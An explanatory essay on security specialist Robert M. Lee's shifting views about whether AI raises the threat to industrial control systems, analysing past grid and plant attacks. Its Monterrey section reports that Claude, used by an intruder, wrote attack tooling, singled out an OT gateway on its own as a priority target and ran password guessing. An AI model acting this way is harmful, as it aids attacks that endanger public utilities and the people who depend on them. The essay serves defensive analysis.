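# Robert M. Lee on whether AI raises the threat to industrial control systems

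## Who Robert M. Lee is and what he says about AI-enabled attackers

Robert M. Lee is an American specialist in the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, waterworks, pipelines and factories. He is the co-founder and chief executive of Dragos, a company near Washington that sells security technology and services to the operators of such systems. Many people in cybersecurity fear that artificial intelligence will help attackers cause blackouts, contaminate drinking water or wreck machinery. In January 2026 Lee said there was a lot of hype about this. About six months earlier, he had told Congress in writing that AI would very likely increase the threat to industrial systems.

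### From the Air Force to Dragos

Before he defended control systems, Lee built them on humanitarian missions to places such as Cameroon, where he worked on controls for water filters and wind turbines. He recalled this work in Cyber Focus' *OT Under Threat* (2024), a podcast interview with Frank Cilluffo, and said that when he later asked Air Force colleagues what they did about control systems, they asked him what those were. The Air Force assigned him to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, where he built a mission to identify threats to industrial infrastructure, according to his Dragos company biography, *Robert M. Lee*. He also worked on the attacking side for part of his military career, as Scientific American's *Is the Power Grid Getting More Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks?* noted.

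On the morning of his wedding in December 2015, a caller told Lee that hackers had cut the power in Ukraine. Lee told Cyber Focus that he had blamed squirrels and hung up. A second call, from his colleague Michael Assante, convinced him it was an attack, and he went on to help lead the investigation into the first cyberattack known to have taken down an electric system. He started Dragos because he disliked the response he saw, which was to copy office security measures into power plants. The company has since worked on the second Ukrainian grid attack of 2016, the TRISIS malware used against a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, and the Colonial Pipeline ransomware case of 2021. In 2022 it helped expose PIPEDREAM, a toolkit for attacking many kinds of industrial equipment, before its makers had used it on their targets.

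He also teaches. The SANS Institute, a large cybersecurity training organisation, credits him in its profile *Robert M. Lee* with its course on detecting and responding to industrial attacks. He is a lieutenant colonel in the Army National Guard. In July 2025, in his fifth testimony to Congress, he told the U.S. House of Representatives that he was helping to write a national plan for responding to attacks on industrial systems.

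Much of Lee's reputation comes from telling people that an attack did not happen, or did not happen in the way they had heard. In *Articles and Media*, he lists a 2014 analysis of press reports about a cyberattack on the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline, a 2015 newspaper piece headlined "Security Firm's Iran Report Mostly Hype" and a 2016 analysis of reported Iranian attacks on American infrastructure. On his blog, he disputed the security company SentinelOne's claim that it had found a sophisticated campaign aimed at a European energy company. He explained there that he writes such corrections partly to make sure money is spent on countering real threats. He is equally critical of officials, and told Cyber Focus that Washington lost the attention of grid operators by repeatedly saying there was malware all over the grid and then being unable to say where.

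Lee has always been sceptical of particular claims about the threat, but he takes the danger seriously and does not think industrial attacks are unlikely. In TechTarget's *Dragos' Robert Lee discusses latest ICS threats, hacking back* (2018), he argued that rising threats did not mean the United States was about to suffer catastrophic blackouts. Seven years later, he told the U.S. House of Representatives that the country was unprepared for a major attack on its infrastructure and that people could die.

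Dragos has a commercial stake in both halves of that message. It sells network monitoring, threat detection and related products for industrial sites, and Lee promotes its AI product, EmberAI, in *What If Every Cybersecurity Analyst Had Ten Years of OT Experience?* A large threat brings the company customers, and a reputation for sober analysis makes its warnings easier to believe. When Lee advises utilities to get a better view of their industrial networks, he is recommending the kind of product Dragos sells, although the company gives its platform free to American utilities with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

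In November 2026, Dragos (2026) announced that Rob T. Lee had joined as its first Chief AI Officer, reporting to Robert M. Lee. The two are easy to confuse because both served in the Air Force and at the NSA, both taught at SANS, and interviewers often call Robert M. Lee "Rob". Rob T. Lee spent more than 25 years at SANS and most recently led its AI work, so remarks on AI by "Rob Lee of SANS" may well be his.

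### The equipment, by way of a pump station

Suppose a town pumps treated water up to a tower. A sensor measures the water level in the tower. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer at the pumping station, reads the sensor, starts the pump when the level is low and stops it when the tower is full. This cycle of measuring, deciding and acting is called a control loop, and it runs day and night without anyone operating it.

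The town has a dozen such sites. An operator watches them all from one room using SCADA, software that collects the readings and lets her start or stop a pump remotely. The station also has a safety system, a separate controller that monitors the pressure in the main and shuts the pump down if the pipe is in danger of bursting, whatever the PLC commands. The PLC, the SCADA software and the safety system are all part of the town's industrial control system (ICS).

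Operational technology (OT) is a wider term that covers the control system and every other computer, network and device that monitors or controls physical equipment, while information technology (IT) covers the town's email, payroll and water bills. In Cyber Focus, Lee sums up OT as everything in IT "plus physics". He classifies devices by what depends on them, so he counts an ordinary office printer as OT if a factory has to stop without the labels it prints.

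A thief who breaks into the billing system gets customer data, whereas someone who takes over the pumps or the chemical dosing can damage equipment or make people ill. Office computers last perhaps two to five years, while industrial equipment commonly lasts 20 to 40. Many industrial systems run continuously for years and have to respond within milliseconds, so routines that suit an office may stop a plant. In the Forcepoint interview *OT and the Art of the Possible with Rob Lee* (2021), Lee warned that companies which paste their IT security controls into a plant will "cause more damage than Russia". He told the U.S. House of Representatives that 95 percent of cybersecurity spending goes to IT and 5 percent to OT, an estimate he called anecdotal.

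### Why a break-in is not yet an attack on the process

In October 2015 SANS published "The ICS Cyber Kill Chain", in which Assante and Lee divided an industrial attack into two stages. In Stage 1 the attackers get in and gather information. In Stage 2 they develop an attack on the physical process and carry it out. For the pump station, Stage 1 might begin with a clerk's stolen password and end with a copy of the station's engineering drawings, while the water still flows as before. In Stage 2 the attackers have to find a change to the pumps that would do harm, confirm that it would work, and carry it out despite the operator and the safety system.

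Many intrusions never get that far. Lee told Cyber Focus about a mid-sized electric utility that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group attributed to China, had broken into. The group tried for more than 300 days to get from the company's office systems into the ones that run its operations, and failed. A newspaper could have truthfully reported that Chinese hackers were inside an American power company, and many readers would have concluded that the hackers could cut the power.

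Intrusions into the industrial network also vary in severity. Lee told Forcepoint that one should ask whether an intruder reached stored data or gained control. He thought SolarWinds, in which hackers spread through compromised network-management software, was worse than the press suggested because, he said, it gave them direct remote control over parts of critical infrastructure. That is much more serious than a stolen password, but it falls short of a completed Stage 2 because, in his account, nobody used the control to disrupt anything.

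The two stages are harder for defenders to tell apart. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on the Stuxnet attack, testified alongside Lee to the U.S. House of Representatives in 2025 that spies and saboteurs can use the same tools to get in and look around. Researchers who found Stuxnet in 2010 first took it for an espionage program. They learned that its purpose was to sabotage centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant only after dissecting the code. An intrusion that begins as spying can also turn into sabotage if the attackers change their minds. Lee told Cyber Focus that the Volt Typhoon group has been taking engineering drawings and pictures of operators' screens from carefully chosen power sites, and he regards this as preparation for disruption.

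A company can also stop working without suffering a Stage 2 attack. Ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the American East Coast, at about five in the morning on 7 May 2021. By six the company had shut its 5,500-mile pipeline, which stayed closed for nearly a week. As Zetter told the U.S. House of Representatives, the criminals apparently reached only the IT network, and the company closed the line because it feared they would get into the OT network next.

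Lee led the industrial side of the response to the Colonial attack, which makes one of his later remarks a little surprising. In Cyber Daily's *OT overload* (2026), he discussed the cyberattack that halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. He said he wanted to see more detail but did not see how it could have caused so much downtime without hitting the operations side. That inference is shaky, because the long stoppage at Colonial followed from an attack that seems never to have touched the controls. He is right, though, that a carmaker loses far more money from idle production lines than from a broken website.

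### What he has said about AI in attackers' hands

A short search of Lee's interviews, testimony and articles found no statements from 2023 or 2024 on attackers using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, though an untranscribed talk may well contain one. His March 2024 interview at the S4 industrial security conference, as reported in Industrial Cyber's *Dragos' Lee provides insights on OT threats and detection strategies* (2024), covered PIPEDREAM, poor monitoring and the risk that criminals would get hold of state tools, but not AI. In a podcast that February, Bridging the Gap's *Lesley Carhart on the Impact of AI on Cybersecurity* (2024), a Dragos employee did discuss how AI helps attackers target PLCs, but Carhart's views are not evidence of Lee's.

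Lee's earliest remark that touches on AI dates from September 2024, when he complained to Cyber Focus about people in government who hear of real attacks in Ukraine and respond by asking, "what about AI and quantum?" Later in the conversation he recalled a question in Congress about what water utilities were doing on quantum encryption. His answer was that they needed a firewall. He was objecting that officials chase new subjects while utilities lack basic protection. This is consistent with his later doubts about AI-enabled attackers, but it doesn't show that he already held them, because he wasn't discussing what an attacker could do with a language model.

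However, in his first clear statement on AI-enabled attackers, Lee expected the threat to grow. At the July 2025 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Morgan Luttrell suggested that AI would advance weapons like Stuxnet until defences could not keep up, and Zetter agreed. Afterwards the subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked Lee in writing what new risks AI-enabled tools brought to critical infrastructure. Lee replied that the full effect on attackers and defenders remained to be seen, but that AI "will very likely increase the scale and sophistication of threats against OT systems". He added that AI might allow malware to change in response to the defences it meets, and he expected AI to continue the trend towards more capable and more common malware. He was more guarded than Zetter about how quickly this would happen.

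Lee's plainly sceptical statement about AI-enabled attackers came on 19 January 2026, in an interview with Cyber Daily, an Australian trade publication. He said industrial attacks were rare and serious until 2021, because each had to be built for one particular kind of plant at great expense. PIPEDREAM then showed that attackers could reuse a single tool across industries. By 2024 Dragos had found evidence of states sharing infrastructure and knowledge with non-state groups, and activists and ransomware gangs were becoming more capable. Lee said the next phase would come from companies rolling out AI and complicated automation in their own operations, and he worried about the added complexity and connectivity. He mentioned AI-enabled attacks in passing: "It's not the AI cyber threats – I think there's a lot of hype there".

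The remark is a single clause in an answer about something else. In it, Lee ranks AI-equipped attackers as a lesser concern than AI installed by plant owners, which he discussed again the next month in Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026). He does not say that attackers gain nothing from AI, and the remark is consistent with his written answer of 2025 if "a lot of hype" is read as a judgement about how much people exaggerate. Still, his emphasis changed. He described a growing threat when Congress asked him directly about AI, but dismissed it six months later when he was choosing his own subject.

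He gave Cyber Daily no explicit reason for doing so. The most likely reason is that, by his account, attackers before 2021 had to learn each site, because a unit in an oil and gas facility had almost nothing in common with an electric substation. If learning the site is the hard part of an attack, AI that writes code quickly removes a smaller obstacle. But Lee said in the same interview that attackers need less site-specific knowledge than they used to, since plants that differ in their physics now share many of their digital components.

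## Why knowledge of the physical process limits industrial attacks

Lee's testimony to Congress, and the post-mortems that he and his company have published since 2016, contain a fuller argument than his passing remark about hype. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause a planned physical effect, an attacker has to know how to give the equipment orders, how the particular site is set up and how the process will respond.
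2. Plants differ so much that knowledge of one is of little use at the next.
3. Attackers have seldom been short of code.
4. A tool that mainly writes code therefore changes little.

The argument concerns planned effects, and much of the evidence against it comes from attacks that needed very little planning.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose an attacker has got into the network of the town's pump station and wants to burst the main.

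Protocol knowledge is knowing how to send the PLC a command it will execute. It is the easiest of the three to get. Many industrial devices accept commands in Modbus, a protocol that the manufacturer Modicon published in 1979, and many such protocols do not check who sent a command.

Site knowledge is knowing how a particular station is wired, configured and run. In the memory of a programmable logic controller (PLC), a pump is a numbered location, and an outsider cannot tell from the number alone whether it stands for a pump, a valve or a level sensor. The attacker also has to learn what the operator sees on screen and when the safety system will activate.

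Process knowledge means understanding the engineering well enough to predict what a command will do. To burst a water pipe, for example, an attacker has to work out how the pressure will respond and whether it can exceed the pipe's limit before something shuts the pump down. An attacker who knew only the protocol could send commands at random and perhaps stop the water, but the operator would notice, and someone would drive out and run the pumps by hand.

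In 2017 Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, researchers outside Dragos, examined how an attacker might gather all this. For *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, they built a small test system from equipment that real utilities use. A copy of the control program from an engineer's laptop included notes identifying the valves, but the same program taken straight from the PLC could consist of bare addresses, which they found extremely difficult to interpret without other sources. No single device held all the information an attacker needed. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed also had to falsify what operators saw on their displays, because erasing log files does not hide a plant's abnormal behaviour. The experiment shows what an attacker has to find out, but it doesn't measure how long a skilled team would take.

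To show how much plants differ, Lee cited a carbon cracker at an oil and gas facility, a substation and a self-driving truck at a mine in Cyber Daily. Even two substations belonging to the same company can be almost entirely different, according to *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report by his company, Dragos, on a Ukrainian blackout.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

Stuxnet required all three kinds of knowledge. In his July 2025 testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2025), Lee said it had shown that physical destruction was possible when engineers and plant operators worked alongside programmers and hackers. Zetter gave the details at the same hearing. The attackers had to understand the Siemens control software, the materials and parts of the Iranian centrifuges, and the behaviour of uranium gas. They tested the attack on centrifuges they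 had built to the same design. Stuxnet then damaged only some centrifuges at a time and slowed others so that the separated gas mixed again, while hiding its changes from engineers who inspected the PLCs. It went undetected for about three years, until a later version spread too widely.

Dragos concluded in 2017 that nobody could reasonably reuse Stuxnet elsewhere, because its makers had built it around one plant. But Stuxnet also used four software flaws unknown to defenders at the time, and few organisations could have written it. So although Stuxnet is good evidence that sabotage of this kind takes engineers, it does little to show that writing the code was the easy part.

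The Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 supports the claim about code much better. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, a joint study by SANS and E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information), Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) traced the attack to emails with infected Office documents. The attackers appear to have had access for more than six months before they cut the power. They stole passwords, entered the control networks through the companies' own remote connections and learned three different systems for managing distribution, one at each company. They then took over the operators' workstations and opened the breakers from the operators' own screens.

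At least 27 substations went offline, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The malware found on the companies' computers gave the attackers access and delayed the repairs, but it could not have caused the outage by itself. Lee and colleagues thought the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance. They inferred much of that reconnaissance from how well the attackers had coordinated their moves, since nobody had reported seeing it. The attackers also wrote some specialised code, including malicious firmware that disabled communications equipment at substations, and had probably tested it on their own devices.

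The attackers mostly needed knowledge of the site, because it takes little physics to know that opening a breaker cuts the current. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power the same day, although Dragos later reported that some sites went without automated control for up to a year. Lee and his co-authors rated the national effect as low.

A year later the attackers put much of this knowledge into software. On 17 December 2016 the malware that Dragos calls CRASHOVERRIDE hit a single transmission substation in Kyiv. It could send commands to breakers without a person entering them, and *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to disrupt a grid semi-autonomously. Power came back after about an hour, according to Technical.ly.

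CRASHOVERRIDE weakens the premise that knowledge transfers poorly, because knowledge of how one grid works can be used against another, even if knowledge of a particular substation cannot. Dragos judged that attackers could reuse CRASHOVERRIDE immediately in Europe and parts of Asia and the Middle East, and in North America after a small amount of work, because grids run on similar principles everywhere. The attackers would still have needed to supply a file listing the devices at each target. Dragos thought that adapting CRASHOVERRIDE to industries other than electricity would take more than new protocols.

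The blackout may also have been only the first step of a more ambitious plan. Dragos later reassessed the attack and found that the attackers had used the malware to try to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. SecurityWeek reported that Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher behind the reassessment, believed the attackers wanted wider outages and a destructive event. They caused the blackout but achieved neither of those goals. Dragos said the relay attack failed "as implemented", which leaves open whether better programming would have made it work.

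### TRISIS and PIPEDREAM

In 2017, the TRISIS attackers targeted the Saudi plant's safety system. They first had to reach a computer that could communicate with its Triconex safety controller, and they had to write replacement instructions for that model. The plant had made the attack easier by leaving the controller's physical key in the position that allows reprogramming. Jimmy Wylie, a Dragos malware analyst who led the company's work on TRISIS, writes in *Understanding ICS Malware* (2025) that TRISIS probably caused several shutdowns at the site. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a flaw in the code had triggered the shutdowns, which alerted the engineers.

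Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (December 2017) considered whether an attacker who controlled a safety system might shut down the plant or damage it. Dragos judged a shutdown easier and more likely. Almost any unexplained change would be enough, because operators who no longer trust their safety system stop the process while they investigate. To damage the plant, an attacker would have to know exactly where removing a protection would let the process run out of control with no mechanical safeguard to stop it. Dragos thought attackers probably could not learn this by spying on the network alone. It also thought that reusing the attack at another plant with the same Triconex equipment would be extremely difficult, because engineers configure each safety system for its own process.

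That supports the premises about knowledge, although Dragos could not establish what the attackers meant to do because it did not have the files containing the replacement instructions. The case also suggests that code can be a problem for attackers. A programming flaw gave them away, and better code might have kept them hidden for longer. Wylie notes that they loaded several versions of the malware during the intrusion.

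The 2022 toolkit PIPEDREAM fits the argument less well. Its makers understood an unusually wide range of industrial protocols and devices, and probably had money to buy equipment for testing. According to Dragos' *PIPEDREAM*, they also made the tools simple enough for less knowledgeable attackers to use. The toolkit could reprogram or disable controllers from two manufacturers and change the speed of certain motors. It could probably be adapted to many more devices, because it abused components that competing manufacturers share. In *ICS/OT Cybersecurity Year in Review 2022* (2023), Dragos counted more than 500 suppliers using one of these, the control software CODESYS, and more than 4,200 using OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data.

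An attacker with PIPEDREAM no longer has to learn those protocols, because the toolkit supplies them. At the S4 conference in 2024, Industrial Cyber reported, Lee compared it to very good engineering software. He imagined a military planner who asks for 30 people, 18 months and $20 million to attack a factory. The published transcript is garbled here, but he seems to have said that a tool like PIPEDREAM would cut the preparation to about six hours. Even as an illustration, such a large drop is surprising from someone who thinks attackers lack knowledge.

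Nobody has tested the six-hour figure. PIPEDREAM was discovered before it caused any physical effect, and it is unclear how much site work its operators still had to do. Dragos thought they intended to target gas liquefaction and electric power facilities. Lee told Cyber Daily that the toolkit could cause disruption or destruction "if the physics allowed it". PIPEDREAM's users could order a motor to change speed without knowing how to program its controller, but they would still have to know whether the change would break anything.

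In 2025, groups that Dragos tracks stole configuration files from industrial sites and mapped control loops, working out which measurements drive which equipment. That July, Lee told the House Committee on Homeland Security that some groups were studying American infrastructure and its weaknesses. He saw no significant immediate threat from them but thought they might be building up the knowledge for later. The thefts suggest that attackers still lack detailed knowledge of their targets, though each theft gives them more of it. Because industrial equipment lasts so long, drawings stolen in 2025 may still describe a plant fairly well in 2035.

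### Disruption with little knowledge

Lee's own remark that even a carbon cracker and a water pump now share many digital components is one of the best objections to the premise that plants differ. Zetter similarly told Congress that manufacturers have replaced complex proprietary systems with simpler, standard ones, which makes it easier to design attacks that work in many places. At S4, Lee said he expected water utilities to make the same change over the following three to five years as they replaced old equipment that was never digital or connected. He thought ransomware had hit manufacturers so hard partly because their digital systems had become alike.

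This growing similarity affects the three kinds of knowledge unequally. An attacker who has learned one common protocol can use it at many plants, and some of what he learns about one site's software will help at the next. His knowledge of one physical process helps him much less elsewhere, because a cracking unit and a pump can run on the same controller and still fail for different reasons.

A January 2024 attack in the Ukrainian city of Lviv shows how little an attacker may need. The attack was far simpler than Stuxnet, yet it left residents without heating. Dragos' *Impact of FrostyGoop Modbus Malware on Connected OT Systems* describes the target as a district energy company that supplied heating to over 600 apartment buildings. The attackers sent Modbus commands to the company's heating controllers, causing inaccurate measurements and malfunctions. Repairs took almost two days. In *How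 to Protect Against FrostyGoop*, Dragos judges that the attackers likely used the FrostyGoop malware and reached the controllers directly over the internet.

Zetter told Congress about a researcher who searched for exposed equipment of this kind in 2013 and found 30,000 connected systems that anyone could enter without logging in. They included two hydroelectric plants in New York. She argued that attackers could cause considerable disruption or damage with attacks far less sophisticated than Stuxnet.

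Most of Lee's argument does not apply to crude disruption. An attacker who only wants the heating to fail doesn't have to predict how the process will respond, and the differences between plants matter less because many plants will stop if their controllers receive nonsense. The attacker still has to find a reachable device and send it commands it will accept. A tool that writes code for industrial protocols can do a good part of that work, so the conclusion that such a tool changes little does not hold for such attacks.

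The argument is much stronger for planned destruction. Stuxnet's makers had to build their own centrifuges to test it. The Kyiv attackers caused a blackout but failed to disable the relays, and Dragos could not see how the TRISIS attackers would have learned enough from the network alone to cause damage reliably. These cases support the claim that attackers need knowledge of the site and process. They only partly support the claim that attackers seldom lacked code, because TRISIS had a flaw and Stuxnet's programming was exceptional. The 2015 blackout falls between the two kinds of attack, because the attackers spent months learning about the sites but did hardly any engineering.

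The rarity of industrial malware, which Lee's supporters might cite, cannot show that lack of knowledge held attackers back. By June 2025 Wylie had counted only nine examples, beginning with Stuxnet. Lack of knowledge could explain the small number, but Lee has also offered two other explanations. He told Cyber Daily that until 2021 states held back partly because they did not know what retaliation an attack might bring. At S4 he estimated that defenders monitor the internal traffic of less than 5 percent of the world's industrial infrastructure, so they may be missing many cases.

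### ZionSiphon, written partly with AI

On 16 April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) reported that the malware was designed to check that it was in the right country and at the right kind of plant, and then to tamper with chlorine doses and pressure. Darktrace found parts of the code unfinished and thought the malware was probably still in development.

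Dragos had examined the same malware in March and was much more dismissive. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, Wylie called it a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a large language model. It tried to recognise desalination plants by looking for programs and folders that do not exist at such plants, and he thought a model had probably guessed their names. The files it was supposed to alter to change the chlorine dose were also fictional, so fixing the faulty country check would not have made it work. Its makers would have had to study water treatment and the particular plant they wanted to disrupt. Wylie estimated that this would take months and probably require a separate break-in to collect the information.

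Other analysts agreed that the ZionSiphon malware did not work, but were less sure where it came from. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* describes it as probably a mock-up or a non-functional proof of concept, made with a limited understanding of how plants work. DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* treats AI assistance as only a possibility and suggests its developers may have wanted to send a threatening signal.

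The invented file names are what we would expect, if Lee is right, from an author who can generate code but has never seen the plant. But Dragos also found errors in ZionSiphon's routines for spreading by USB stick and deleting itself, which require no knowledge of water treatment. Because its author got both the plant details and the ordinary programming wrong, ZionSiphon tells us little about what a competent author could do with the same AI. A better programmer or a better model could have fixed those routines, but the program would still have searched for files that no desalination plant contains.

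## Where Lee grants that AI matters

Lee conceded more about AI as 2026 went on, probably in part because of a break-in at a Mexican water utility that his company helped investigate. During the break-in, the AI correctly identified a real industrial system that its user had not asked about.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker broke into a series of Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. In late February the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, and Gambit asked Dragos to examine that intrusion. Dragos published the findings in May in *AI in the Breach*, which was written by one of its analysts, not by Lee.

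The attacker used commercial AI models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Dragos studied more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had generated. The main tool was a 17,000-line program that Claude had written in full and named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules used publicly known techniques to do what intruders in office networks usually do, such as steal passwords and move from one machine to the next. Claude kept revising the program as parts of it failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling compromised machines into a professional one within two days. Dragos estimated that AI had cut days or weeks of tool-writing to hours.

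The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server running vNode, a platform that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. The attacker had not told it to look for operational technology (OT). According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude rated the platform as high-value because of its importance to national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. It found that a single password protected the page, read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, which all failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or gained a view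 of the utility's industrial operations.

All of this belongs to Stage 1 of Lee's two-stage scheme. Yet Dragos promoted its full report as covering "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", which many readers will take to mean that the attacker got into the OT environment.

The analyst wrote that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities", and complained that public discussion had sometimes amplified fear and hype about autonomous AI attacks. But the same article describes an attacker with no meaningful knowledge of OT and adds that "Claude provided that context autonomously". Dragos was blunter about the missing knowledge on the download page for its *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, where it wrote, "The AI provided it." If the AI made up for the attacker's lack of knowledge about industrial systems,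 it seems odd to insist that it contributed nothing specific to OT.

Both statements can be true if a "capability" means a technique for acting on industrial equipment. Claude wrote nothing that could send commands to a PLC, and it guessed passwords as it might have on any office server. Its contribution was recognizing that this server mattered. An OT specialist would have seen that immediately, and an ordinary criminal could have found out by looking up the product's name. But a criminal after government records has little reason to look up one server among many, whereas Claude did so as part of a general survey.

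Recognising a gateway is also very different from knowing how to burst a water main, so the Monterrey case doesn't refute Lee's premises about site and process knowledge. It doesn't confirm them either, because the attempt ended at a login page, before the attacker needed any such knowledge. If one of the guesses had been right, we might have learned much more about what Claude could do with a working view of the plant.

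The evidence on speed is better, though it comes from a single case. Dragos reported that Claude identified the gateway within hours of entering the office network, and its experienced analysts estimated that a person would normally take considerably longer. Their estimate is plausible, but nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI to measure the difference.

### More attackers

Dragos drew a broader conclusion from the case. Far more attackers understand IT than OT, so an AI that points out industrial systems to those who know IT could increase the number of attacks on OT without making any of them more sophisticated. WaterISAC, the water sector's threat-sharing body, similarly warned members in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI was widening the pool of capable attackers and shortening the time utilities have to respond, although AI-enabled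 attacks were "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

Lee made this argument himself in July 2026, in slides for the OTCEP Forum, an industrial security conference in Singapore. He wrote that the barrier between understanding protocols and having working tools "has collapsed", and that more IT attackers would turn to operational technology (OT).

That differs greatly from his remark about hype in January, when he already expected more frequent attacks, but not because of AI. In February, in the slides for his company's annual threat briefing, *2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, Lee (2026) wrote that specialisation among human attackers was lowering the barrier to attacks. One new group, which Dragos calls SYLVANITE, exploited flaws in remote-access products within 48 hours of their disclosure and passed the access on to VOLTZITE, a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. AI appeared in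 those slides only as something plant owners were installing. But in June, in his article launching EmberAI, he wrote that adversaries used automation and AI to speed up reconnaissance and improve their targeting.

On 10 September Lee presented a webinar with Garrett Bladow, a Dragos engineer. In its description of *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), Dragos announced an "AI era" in which adversaries use AI to accelerate attacks on OT, and promised to explain "why AI marks the fastest shift yet". This is promotional copy, so it is weak evidence for what Lee thinks. But the subtitle was "What's Real, What's Hype", and Dragos promised to cover what Monterrey "does and doesn't prove". Dragos also said Lee would draw on non-public work with frontier AI labs, so he may have seen evidence that outsiders cannot assess.

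The next day the World Economic Forum published Lee's essay *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026). Its section on threats discusses KAMACITE, which had spent months mapping control loops across American infrastructure, and ELECTRUM, the group Lee holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. It does not mention attackers who use AI. If Lee had come to see them as the main danger, he would probably have mentioned them, even in an essay mostly about adoption.

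Lee's forecast of more attackers is close to what he told Congress in July 2025, before he began talking about hype, so he seems to have changed only his emphasis there. His claim that a barrier has already collapsed is new and seems to be a change of view. He concedes much of his case by making it, because if an attacker who understands a protocol can now easily get a working tool, AI does matter for crude disruption like that in Lviv.

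He has not conceded the same about site or process knowledge. In June he wrote that it takes years of experience to understand engineering processes and how cyber events lead to physical consequences.

Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint goes further. He told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that AI makes it worthwhile for attackers to study equipment they will never encounter again, because the work now takes about three minutes and costs about three dollars. The figures are obviously rhetorical, but cheap one-off work would remove the expense that Lee thought had helped keep attacks rare before 2021.

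### AI installed by plant owners

Lee has been much more consistent about the AI that companies put into their own plants. Two days after the Cyber Daily interview appeared, he was due to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos on a panel that Dragos announced as "On Guard, from Deep Sea to Orbit". The following month, he developed his argument in an essay on the Dragos website.

Industrial companies have used machine learning for years to forecast the weather or model their operations. Lee was not particularly worried by this, because people still made the critical decisions. At the pump station, such a system might predict tomorrow's demand for water, and an operator who found the prediction absurd could ignore it. But he is concerned that companies are beginning to move AI into the control loop. The system would then decide when to run the pumps, perhaps to use cheap electricity, and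 a bad decision could leave the tower empty before anyone noticed.

Lee wrote that early adopters were already installing AI controllers. Companies were also discussing agentic AI, which acts without a person directing each step. They were considering it for mines and for battery, solar and wind farms, and a few had begun to use it. Boards and investors were pushing for this, which left less time to test and to scrutinize new vendors. He thought companies would be adopting these products more slowly if they weren't called AI.

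Lee described two ways this could go wrong. The first is that a vendor disappears. He expects an "AI reset" in which some suppliers fail and others merge, and a plant that relies on one of them might lose the software and its data overnight. He advises companies to ask what a vendor guarantees if it goes bankrupt or is acquired, and whether their own staff could still run the plant by hand, as the Ukrainian distribution companies did in 2015. A plant designed around an AI controller may gradually lose people with those skills.

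The second is an outage that nobody can explain. Suppose the pumps stop. The cause could be a worn bearing, an operator's mistake or an intruder. An AI controller adds another possibility, since it may have stopped the pumps itself for reasons no one recorded. Until the staff know the cause, they can't be sure the pumps are safe to restart or won't stop again.

Many companies already struggle with this. According to Lee's February slides, 30 percent of Dragos' incident response cases began with nothing more definite than "something is wrong". In the same slides, 82 percent of organisations had no criteria for deciding when an operational anomaly calls for a cyber investigation, and 56 percent had no view of their OT networks. These figures come from the company's own engagements, so they may not represent industry as a whole. The task is difficult partly because attackers often use legitimate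 functions. Lee noted that when VOLTZITE copied configuration files, it looked like an engineer troubleshooting.

In his September essay, Lee connected the argument to a December 2025 attack on Poland, which he called the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy resources. The attackers struck systems that manage wind and solar power, the kind of equipment that companies want AI to optimise. According to his February slides, the attackers disabled communications at multiple sites and had access to operational controls, but no customers lost power. Dragos attributes the attack to ELECTRUM with moderate confidence.

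Lee's reasoning here is sound, but he offers little evidence that AI has caused such failures yet. He names no plant that lost an AI vendor and no outage that an AI controller made impossible to explain, and the coming "reset" is a prediction about the market. He also recommends the Dragos Platform by name in the Davos essay. But companies that record nothing inside their plants already have outages they can't explain, so that problem doesn't depend on his forecast about AI.

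When Rob T. Lee joined Dragos as Chief AI Officer in November, he said in the company's announcement that an office can let an AI agent make a mistake and then reverse it, but that this "does not work in a water plant". Robert M. Lee said in the same announcement that the impact of AI on customers' operations "hasn't been fully explored".

### AI for defenders

Dragos has also joined Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program, to search its own software for unknown flaws with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Dragos software sits inside industrial networks, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a way past the defences. In *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, chief technology officer Jon Lavender presented the model as a new tool for established research, not a substitute for it.

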